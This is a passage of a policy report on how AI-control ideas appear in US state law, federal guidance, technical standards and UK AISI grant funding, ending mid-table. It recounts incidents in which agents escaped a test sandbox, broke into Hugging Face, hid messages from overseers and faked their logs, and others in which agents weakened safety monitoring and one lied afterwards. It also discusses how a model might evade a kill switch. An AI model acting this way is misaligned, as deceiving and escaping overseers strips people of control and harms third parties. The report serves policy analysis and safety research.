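The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million the year before. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large frontier developers, but smaller ones must also report serious incidents.

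Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru of Anthropic told lawmakers that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents that summer was not a frontier model. Guru asked whether the threshold should be lowered. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said no company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed.

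A state department must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that an earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The bill's author dropped that power to meet opponents' concerns.

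### What companies disclose about internal use

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics for the framework, and three of them bear on AI control:

- How the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally".
- How it protects the weights of unreleased models from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders.
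- How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

SB 53 reaches level 3 of uptake because companies cannot address the third topic without considering a model that defeats their safeguards. It also reaches level 5 because the law requires them to address that topic. The EU put a similar idea into a voluntary code.

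According to the committee's analysis, however, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could cover oversight in a paragraph about permissions and logs, and it isn't required to have a red team act as a hostile model. Breaking a promise to run such a test is a violation, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework vague.

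Everything in the framework also depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Control researchers worry about agents that escape and attack a power grid, which the definition easily covers. They also worry about an agent quietly spoiling a company's safety research so that some later model turns out dangerous. That case fits the definition badly because the eventual harm may be years away and hard to trace to one incident.

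SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. This requirement is the part of SB 53 best suited to internal agents, because the state should learn about them even when the company has no plans to sell the model.

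A company that makes no risk assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies have an incentive to assess less when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum. The framework limits this somewhat, because a company must describe how it assesses internal use and then follow that description.

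The internal-use summaries are confidential. The committee's analysis lists the removal of internal-use assessments from the bill's publication requirement among the late concessions. Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for the reports that companies send to the EU, but SB 53 also restricts access within government. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the clause that lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions of this kind confusing, since they expect the federal government to take the lead on serious risks to national security.

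Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can also report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover contractors, whom the bill's author removed from the bill late in the process.

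### When a deceptive model becomes an incident

A developer must report any "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true.

The fourth kind of incident does not require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place, which is close to a definition of what control research is meant to prevent. The model must have done this outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The first condition is sensible, because without it every red team that provoked a model into lying would have to file a report. The second condition has turned out to matter more.

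Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to demand logs or examine the model afterwards.

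A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, compared with up to 3% in the EU. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

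### New York copied most of it, and so did Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended act of March 2026 contains neither provision. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the new framework requirements and the definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk as copied from California. Some differences from California's law remain.

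| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the regulator |
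| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting rules | None comparable | Broad |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The power to add rules is probably New York's most useful change for AI control. The new office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to close gaps that California can close only by amending its law. Its parent department already has experience with cyber incident reports from the companies it oversees. However, engineers in New York who raise concerns will have no protection written specifically for frontier AI companies.

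Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena report that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two. They describe every existing state law on the subject as light-touch.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of how well its models could hack. To get accurate results, it turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

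The agents found a flaw in one of OpenAI's own services, used it to get online, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for them. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, outside investigators later found that the agents had left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents discovered the board and 700 joined the attack.

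KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the break-in and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source, and OpenAI identified itself on 21 July.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told lawmakers that these incidents had no human attacker behind them and that OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in the weeks before. The state knew about them from voluntary disclosures. Asked whether any reports had come in through the state's new portal, Snow said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI had not met the threshold. He did not specify which threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies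 report every cybersecurity incident.

Even so, Guru testified that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its model Claude had got into the systems of real organisations during tests. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic went looking only because another company had gone public, which is a good argument for a wide reporting duty.

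### Which condition failed?

The three forms of incident that require harm do not apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

The remaining form is the fourth, the deceptive model. The table gives the arguments on each part of the definition, based on Arnold and Llerena's analysis and what investigators later found.

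| Part of the definition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Agents faked parts of their logs and left secret messages | They may simply have tried every available way to solve the task |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | They left the sandbox, and false logs mislead whoever reads them | Their aim was to get test answers from another company |
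| It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking on a set task and did not intend to provoke deception | It was still a test, with the usual filters off |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack that no person directed | The harm was small and far from 50 deaths or $1 billion |

The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question. That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If any test were enough, developers could choose not to report almost everything that goes wrong before release, when they run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

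The last condition is probably the one that was not met. Arnold and Llerena call it the hardest to satisfy, because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of misbehaviour more serious. This break-in also came nowhere near causing mass injury. They wrote in July, before the investigators reported the faked logs, which add considerable evidence of deception but little of catastrophic risk.

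Cal OES's answer is defensible, but the wording of that condition also allows a broader reading. It requires only a demonstration of increased risk, not actual harm. The agents had just carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The clause would cause trouble even if read generously, because a company must establish that its model was deceptive, and that the deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. A report is supposed to start the investigation that answers those questions. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields like hacking, or that expose a failure of safeguards. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on all three grounds.

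With no legal duty to follow, OpenAI chose who investigated the breach. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which founded the field of AI control. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, which are the first things a control researcher would want to know. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation.

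According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

### Broken promises and hidden reports

The duty to follow one's own framework led to a dispute in February 2026, the law's second month. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the framework called for those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods.

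OpenAI wrote the framework, so it was in effect interpreting its own rule. A court could reject its interpretation, but only if the Attorney General sued. In August, Bauer-Kahan still said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, are closer to the law's fourth form of incident than the Hugging Face breach was. Both happened during routine work, so the exclusion for tests should not apply, and the agents interfered with monitoring directly. The deception requirement is harder to meet. One agent lied about what it had done, but only afterwards, so a lawyer could argue that it had not used deception to get past the monitor. The other had apparently taken an ordinary instruction as permission. OpenAI could again argue that neither case demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

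Outsiders could not readily check whether OpenAI reported these incidents to California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes the names. A company may therefore tell the public more in its own announcements than the state is allowed to.

### California's plans for a stronger law

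OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in late August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation to catch serious events such as break-ins. This would go further towards AI control than anything now in SB 53, because companies would have to run a particular safeguard, whereas the current law has them describe whichever safeguards they choose.

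The request may also suit OpenAI commercially. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a rule would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, called this a regulatory "moat" that smaller developers would struggle to cross, but also thought the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned the governor that young firms, unlike large ones, often cannot absorb such costs.

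The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Newsom wanted advice on placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having outsiders check companies' frameworks and risk assessments, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

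Two of those ideas, a kill switch and yearly outside audits, nearly became law in 2024. SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, would have required both, but Newsom vetoed it. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That is hard to test, but audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at its safeguards beforehand.

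*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need verified plans for containing and shutting down a model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

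The testing proposal could matter most for AI control because it covers models that a company has not released and may never sell. Its value will depend on whether the standards require testers to attack a company's monitor or only to confirm that the company has one.

The same goes for the kill switch. It is easy to check that a cooperative model turns off when someone presses the button. A control test would have the red team try to keep the model running, for example by copying it somewhere the switch does not reach. A switch also helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Hugging Face had ended the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI would have used even a working switch too late.

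The proposals still need legislation, and the inspectors do not exist yet. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria these organisations must meet. The four outside experts named as advisers on the recommendations come mainly from universities and technology policy, and none is listed as affiliated with Redwood or the other groups that originated AI control.

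Eight days before the recommendations, Ziosi (2026) and a dozen colleagues published *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They give advice on putting the existing law, SB 53, into practice and defend its basic design. Companies know the most about their models, so SB 53 lets them choose their own safeguards and relies on them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. Lawmakers can use the resulting information later, when they know more. Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final legislation on the subject and that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

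The weakness in this design became clear over the summer. The state was trusting companies with little power to verify their claims, and the main evidence it was supposed to collect came from press releases. The November recommendations would fix this, and would also make the state rely much less on trust by having it write the standards. One of the Carnegie co-writers has since joined Cal OES, which may help the office interpret the reports it does receive, since its usual work is earthquakes, fires and computer security.

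### Attempts to override the states

Congress could cancel all these duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. President Trump's 2025 spending package at first included a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Government Technology reported that June, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt them. The law firm Cooley advised companies at the time to keep complying, because the state laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

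Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September. Newsom's order cites federal inaction as a reason for California to go further. Every new state requirement gives the AI industry more reason to want a single national rule.

A federal rule would not necessarily be weaker than the state laws. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of SB 53's own incident reporting, provided that the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A company that chose this route and then ignored the federal standard would be breaking California law. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is broader than SB 53 in that its definition of a control incident does not require anyone to get hurt. It is unclear whether its voluntary advice to notify the government would be strict enough to qualify. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing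 them, that guidance would be most of what remained.

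## Do technical standards contain the idea?

Technical standards often use the word "control", but usually to mean ordinary security measures or a person's ability to step in. The best-known standards on AI security and controllability do not cover whether safeguards would hold against the model itself. NIST, the American standards agency, has come closest to covering this, though not in a formal standard. Its January 2026 notice about AI agents mentioned misaligned models in half a sentence, and by October it had a whole guidance document on their uninstructed actions.

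### From proposal to publication

A technical standard is an agreed text on how to build, test or manage something, so that buyers, engineers and inspectors can work from the same requirements. At ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, national members first vote on a proposal. A working group of experts then writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the members vote on a full version before publication. ISO normally gives a project 18, 24 or 36 months. It also issues technical specifications, which need less agreement, for subjects that are still changing.

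NIST's process is simpler. The agency often starts with a public request for information, then writes a draft, takes comments and revises. Most of the results are guidelines that companies are free to ignore, though industry bodies may later turn them into standards.

The lack of a formal standard on AI control is weak evidence against the idea, because there would probably be no standard yet even if the idea were going to last. An international standard proposed in December 2023, the month Redwood's founding paper on AI control appeared, would not be finished until December 2026 on a 36-month schedule.

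A voluntary standard can acquire legal force. In the EU, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has requested and officially listed. The AI Act lets frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice only until such a standard covers their duties, so a later standard could drop or tighten the code's treatment of AI models as possible insiders. California's SB 53 gives standards a smaller role, requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. NIST's texts are not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that they often affect what financial supervisors expect and what buyers demand of suppliers.

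### Half a sentence from NIST

In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, CAISI asked developers, users and security researchers how to keep agents secure. The notice sorts the new risks into three categories. In the first, an outsider attacks the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. In the second, someone has planted a backdoor in the model. In the third, nobody has tampered with the model, but it may still threaten the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information, perhaps because it games its instructions or "otherwise pursue[s] misaligned objectives".

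The third category covers the problem that control researchers study. CAISI listed it with the other two categories six months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but the rest of the notice gives it very little space. The opening summary mentions only hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits". None of the 24 questions mentions misaligned aims, and one of the closest asks how to undo an agent's unwanted actions. Two questions ask whether risks and safeguards differ when a company uses an agent internally, but CAISI left both off its list of nine priority questions for respondents short of time. All seven footnotes cite NIST's own work.

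The notice lists "agent design patterns with trusted models" among the newer safeguards. The phrase might come from control research, since Redwood's 2023 paper used trusted models to oversee an untrusted one. It does not establish a link, though, because security researchers also use trusted models to stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in what it reads.

CAISI took comments for 60 days and promised to post every relevant one without redaction. A comment from Redwood or another originating group would show only that the group had tried to influence NIST. A later guideline that repeated a distinctive proposal from such a comment would be much stronger evidence of influence. One proposal to look for is training the real model to carry out the best attacks the testers have found, since an ordinary security team would be unlikely to think of it. The October guidance has a clause instructing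 operators to red-team their control measures, but the clause does not include this step.

### Helping companies trust their agents

In February CAISI started a programme to produce standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: standards led by industry, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement warns that a lack of confidence in agents could lead to "stunted adoption", but it does not mention misaligned models.

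Under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will hold technical meetings, look for gaps and write voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, but it will not write most of the standards itself. The companies that make agents will therefore have a large say in whether a standard treats those agents as possible adversaries. These companies know the systems best, but they would also have to pay for the extra safeguards.

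The work on identity started with a concept paper whose title begins "Accelerating the Adoption". According to Pillsbury, the project would test whether existing standards for logins and permissions can also establish which agent is acting and what it may do. NIST has kept working on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

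Giving each agent its own identity helps a company find out which of a thousand agents deleted a file and cancel that agent's access. It can also make it harder for an agent to use somebody else's credentials, which is useful against a hostile model as well as a thief. But a coding agent could still use its own identity to sabotage code it has permission to edit.

### Two meanings of a "control overlay"

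NIST is also preparing a computer security series called "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". Readers could easily take the title to mean restraining a superintelligence. The series had a plainer name until an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The "controls" are security measures from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of safeguards for information systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of these measures, with guidance, for a particular setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says an organisation can select measures from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in details the catalogue leaves blank. The proposed overlays include ones for single agents, for several agents working together and for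 companies that develop AI. The descriptions stress that agents plan and act with limited supervision, but do not name the agent as a threat.

An overlay for agents could accommodate the control premise with little rewriting. The catalogue already includes a programme against insider threats, so NIST could add guidance that an insider may be an AI model, as the EU code does. The effect could be considerable because federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems. The plan for the developers' overlay is less promising, since it draws on guidance about secure software and people misusing models, and NIST marks it "resources pending".

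NIST has made slow progress on its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. By 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper, the series listed one annotated outline. It covers predictive AI, such as systems that sort job applications or score borrowers, which are among the systems in the series least like a scheming agent.

NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. One co-author, Xander Davies, works at AISI. But a classification built around attackers has no obvious place for a model that turns against its developer on its own. Other standards could repeat this omission, because NIST (2026) intends the draft's terms to inform them.

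| NIST's work | Stage reached by early December 2026 | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Comments closed on 9 March | Outside attackers, planted backdoors and misaligned models |
| Agent identity | Concept paper, with comments closed on 2 April | Agents with unclear identities or permissions |
| Overlays for agents | Proposed in August 2025, with no draft listed by late October 2026 | Not specified |
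| Classification of attacks | Draft, with comments due by 18 December | People who attack AI systems |
| Practices for training and evaluation | Published in October as voluntary guidance | The agent itself |

### ISO, ETSI and the standards for the AI Act

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the "controllability" of automated AI systems, has the most promising title of the international texts. It calls an AI system controllable if the system "allows a human or another external agent to intervene" in how it works. This is closer to human oversight than to controllability in the strict mathematical sense, though the specification uses engineers' language about a system's states. It covers how people can observe those states and take over from the system, what resources the handover takes, how to handle uncertainty during it, and how to check that all of this works.

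The specification suits cases such as a driver taking the wheel from an automated car. A model trying to keep control would have good reason to misreport its state, and none of the specification's main topics covers a system that resists the handover. The control premise is therefore missing, but the specification came out only about four months after Redwood's paper, which left little opportunity to use the research.

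The incident guide from Japan AISI also uses "controllability", but to mean containment. A company could satisfy the ISO definition by giving an operator a way to intervene, while containment also requires the company to limit the damage before anyone intervenes.

EN 304 223 is a more conventional security standard from ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications. It grew out of a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code that spring and had turned it into a full European standard by early 2026, which is very fast. The standard sets baseline security requirements for the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal. The threats it covers are typically people who poison training data or trick a model with hidden instructions. It asks operators to watch for unexpected behaviour as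 a sign of poisoned or changing data, not of a model with its own aims.

Britain therefore had a quick route to a European standard while AISI was hiring for its first control team, and used it for ordinary cybersecurity. This was reasonable in early 2025, when AISI thought developers had only minimal control measures and there was little established practice to standardise. The government's new money for AISI covers work on technical standards, so Britain could try the same route for control once AISI has a settled way to evaluate monitors.

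CEN and CENELEC, two other European bodies, are writing the standards that support the AI Act. The Commission requested them in 2023, mainly to cover "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

These standards treat control as human oversight, because the Act requires that people can interpret a high-risk system's output, override it and stop it. The Act's cybersecurity provisions refer to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. A standard that followed this wording exactly would cover outsiders and leave the system's own behaviour to other clauses. The drafters could go further, but companies would then complain, with some justification, that the standard required more than the law does.

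### The tenth risk on OWASP's list

OWASP, a nonprofit community of security practitioners, can publish faster because its lists do not go through national votes. In December 2025 it issued a list of the ten main security risks of AI agents. Most of the entries are about outsiders hijacking an agent's goals or misusing its tools, or failures spreading from one agent to another, but the tenth is "rogue agents".

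OWASP defines a rogue agent as a malicious or compromised agent that departs from its intended function or authorised scope. The entry focuses on how the agent behaves after this departure, even if an outsider caused it. Its examples include scheming and reward hacking. The suggested defences include "watchdog" agents that check other agents' behaviour, and a way to shut an agent down quickly.

This puts OWASP at level 2 of uptake and most of the way to level 3. Its defences are meant for an agent that only appears obedient, which is more than the formal standards offer. However, the entry groups hijacked agents with agents that go wrong on their own, so a security team could prepare only for hijacking and believe it had covered the whole risk.

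The list has no legal force, but informal security lists can gain some. The payment card industry included OWASP's older list of risks to web applications in its security rules, which shops must follow to accept cards. The agent list is too new to have been adopted in a similar way.

### Testing a clause from the October guidance

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 continue the January notice, repeating its definition of an agent almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Their definition of a control incident drops the notice's first two categories and keeps the third. The guidance followed a summer in which agents from several companies escaped their tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). That probably explains why the neglected third category got its own document.

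The practices are guidance, but they have numbered clauses like a standard, so the five levels of uptake apply to them in the same way. Under clause 1.8, operators should build security measures "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses.

The clause narrowly fails the test for using the word "control", because the word appears only in "security controls", a phrase that could apply to any computer system. The document as a whole passes, since clause 1.6 refers to an "SI control policy" and clause 1.9 to "SI control measures".

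**Recognising the problem.** It passes easily. The agent does the exploiting, and the sentence does not mention a criminal or a careless user.

**Accepting the control premise.** The clause partly meets this criterion. A company could comply by closing the gaps that an eager agent would use to finish its task, which would have helped against OpenAI's agents. But a model deliberately working against the company might leave every gap alone during testing and use one months later. The clause contains no instruction for operators to prepare for that.

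The clause changes practice only if somebody acts on it. It refers to two items in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, on assessing risks and choosing responses to them. A company that already follows the framework might therefore add a line about agents to its list of risks and change nothing else. Real evidence of a change in practice would be a redesigned sandbox, or a failed test that led the company to fix the problem.

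Clause 1.8 does not impose a duty, since it has no deadline or penalty. But if a large developer promised in its published safety framework to follow the clause, SB 53 would oblige it to keep that promise.

Other parts of the guidance are more demanding than clause 1.8. Operators should record near-misses, in which an agent could easily have caused a control incident but did not, and should automate their response to the scenarios they have planned for. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance applies especially to models that are not yet on the market or have reduced safeguards, the models that control researchers worry about most. According to Johnson, the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president had told Congress that month that frontier companies were doing almost exactly that, because the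 logs are too long for people to read.

The guidance may eventually affect a more established document, SP 800-61, which is NIST's general guide to responding to computer security incidents. NIST's report on the May workshop about AI incidents lists updating that guide as a key area for future work. Organisations far outside the AI industry use it, and Japan's institute used it as a starting point. If NIST adds control incidents to the guide, security teams will have to consider that an AI system they installed could be the attacker. They would also need a way to rank the severity of such incidents, but the October guidance leaves a common scale for later.

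The choice of auditor also matters. The guidance recommends independent outside auditors, and some critics quoted by Johnson think AI companies should rely less on small groups like METR and Redwood and use established cybersecurity firms, which have more staff and more experience of break-ins. But those firms would probably audit against the written clauses. An auditor working from clause 1.8 would look for open gaps, with no instruction to consider what later opportunity a model might be waiting for.

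## Who funds and does academic research on AI control?

Standards bodies can set a test for AI control only once researchers agree on one, and few researchers work on the subject. AISI has tried to expand the field by funding university scientists to work on control. Control is one of the two aims of its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, and Redwood's chief executive helped to write that part of the call for proposals. But in a sample of eleven projects the programme funds, only one is clearly about control.

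### £27 million under the name "alignment"

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A project could receive up to £1 million, and Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. An Amazon executive said the credits would let researchers "run control experiments", which could mean experiments on AI control or experiments with a control group.

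The fund reached £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders joined at the same time.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. If all £27 million went into grants, the average grant would be £450,000. The true average may be lower, because the government described the money as "available" in February, and AISI's website described it as awarded only later.

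In February AISI also promised a second round of grants for the summer, but it now says on the home page of *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expects to offer other academic grants, which the extra £120 million from the Treasury could fund. For now, a university group that formed around a first-round grant cannot plan on a second one from the same fund.

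### Redwood's part in the call

In its official notice, *The Alignment Project*, the UK government asks applicants how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things "even when they are attempting to carry out such actions". The question states the premise of AI control without using the term. Because the call offers funding, it counts as level 4 uptake as well as level 3.

Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists eleven research areas in the call, including control, under the name "monitoring and red teaming". UK AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* describes control in detail as restricting what AI systems can do and having other models watch them, and credits the approach to a 2024 work by Shlegeris and Greenblatt. AISI wants tests to give some assurance that a scheming model could not cause a catastrophe, which is almost the same as Redwood's idea.

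Shlegeris and four others wrote this part of the call. Their names appear on the version for AI safety researchers, *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025). That version says the fund is for "AI control and alignment research", while the fund's website refers only to "AI alignment research". A physicist or economist who came through the website could therefore easily have missed the control label, which was prominent in the version for specialists.

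In the control section, 10 of the 16 citations on failures that take only a few actions are to work by Shlegeris, Greenblatt or both, but the part on tampering with other models' training cites neither of them by name. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. Shlegeris also sits on the fund's seven-member advisory board.

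This is one of the clearest traceable links between control research and a public programme. The drawback is that people with a stake in a larger control field helped decide what the public should pay for. Few others had the expertise to write the list of research areas in 2025, and AISI evidently wanted to change this. It invited new research groups to form and thought many of the areas would need teams of three to ten people.

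### Looking for control among the grants

The table classifies eleven of the fund's projects, counting a project as control research if it studies whether a safeguard would work against a model that resists it. AISI described three of the projects as examples of the fund's range. Descriptions of four more come from Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, of two from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and of one each from the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

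| Project | Who and where | Is it about control? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against "resistant behaviors" | Kong, University of Alberta | Yes: can corrective training be trusted on a model that resists it? |
| Models' awareness that they are being tested | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Partly: the results would help people who test safeguards |
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Bergemann, Yale; Morris, MIT; and colleagues | Partly: rules and incentives for AI systems |
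| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Jin, University of Toronto | Partly: keeping control when several agents work together |
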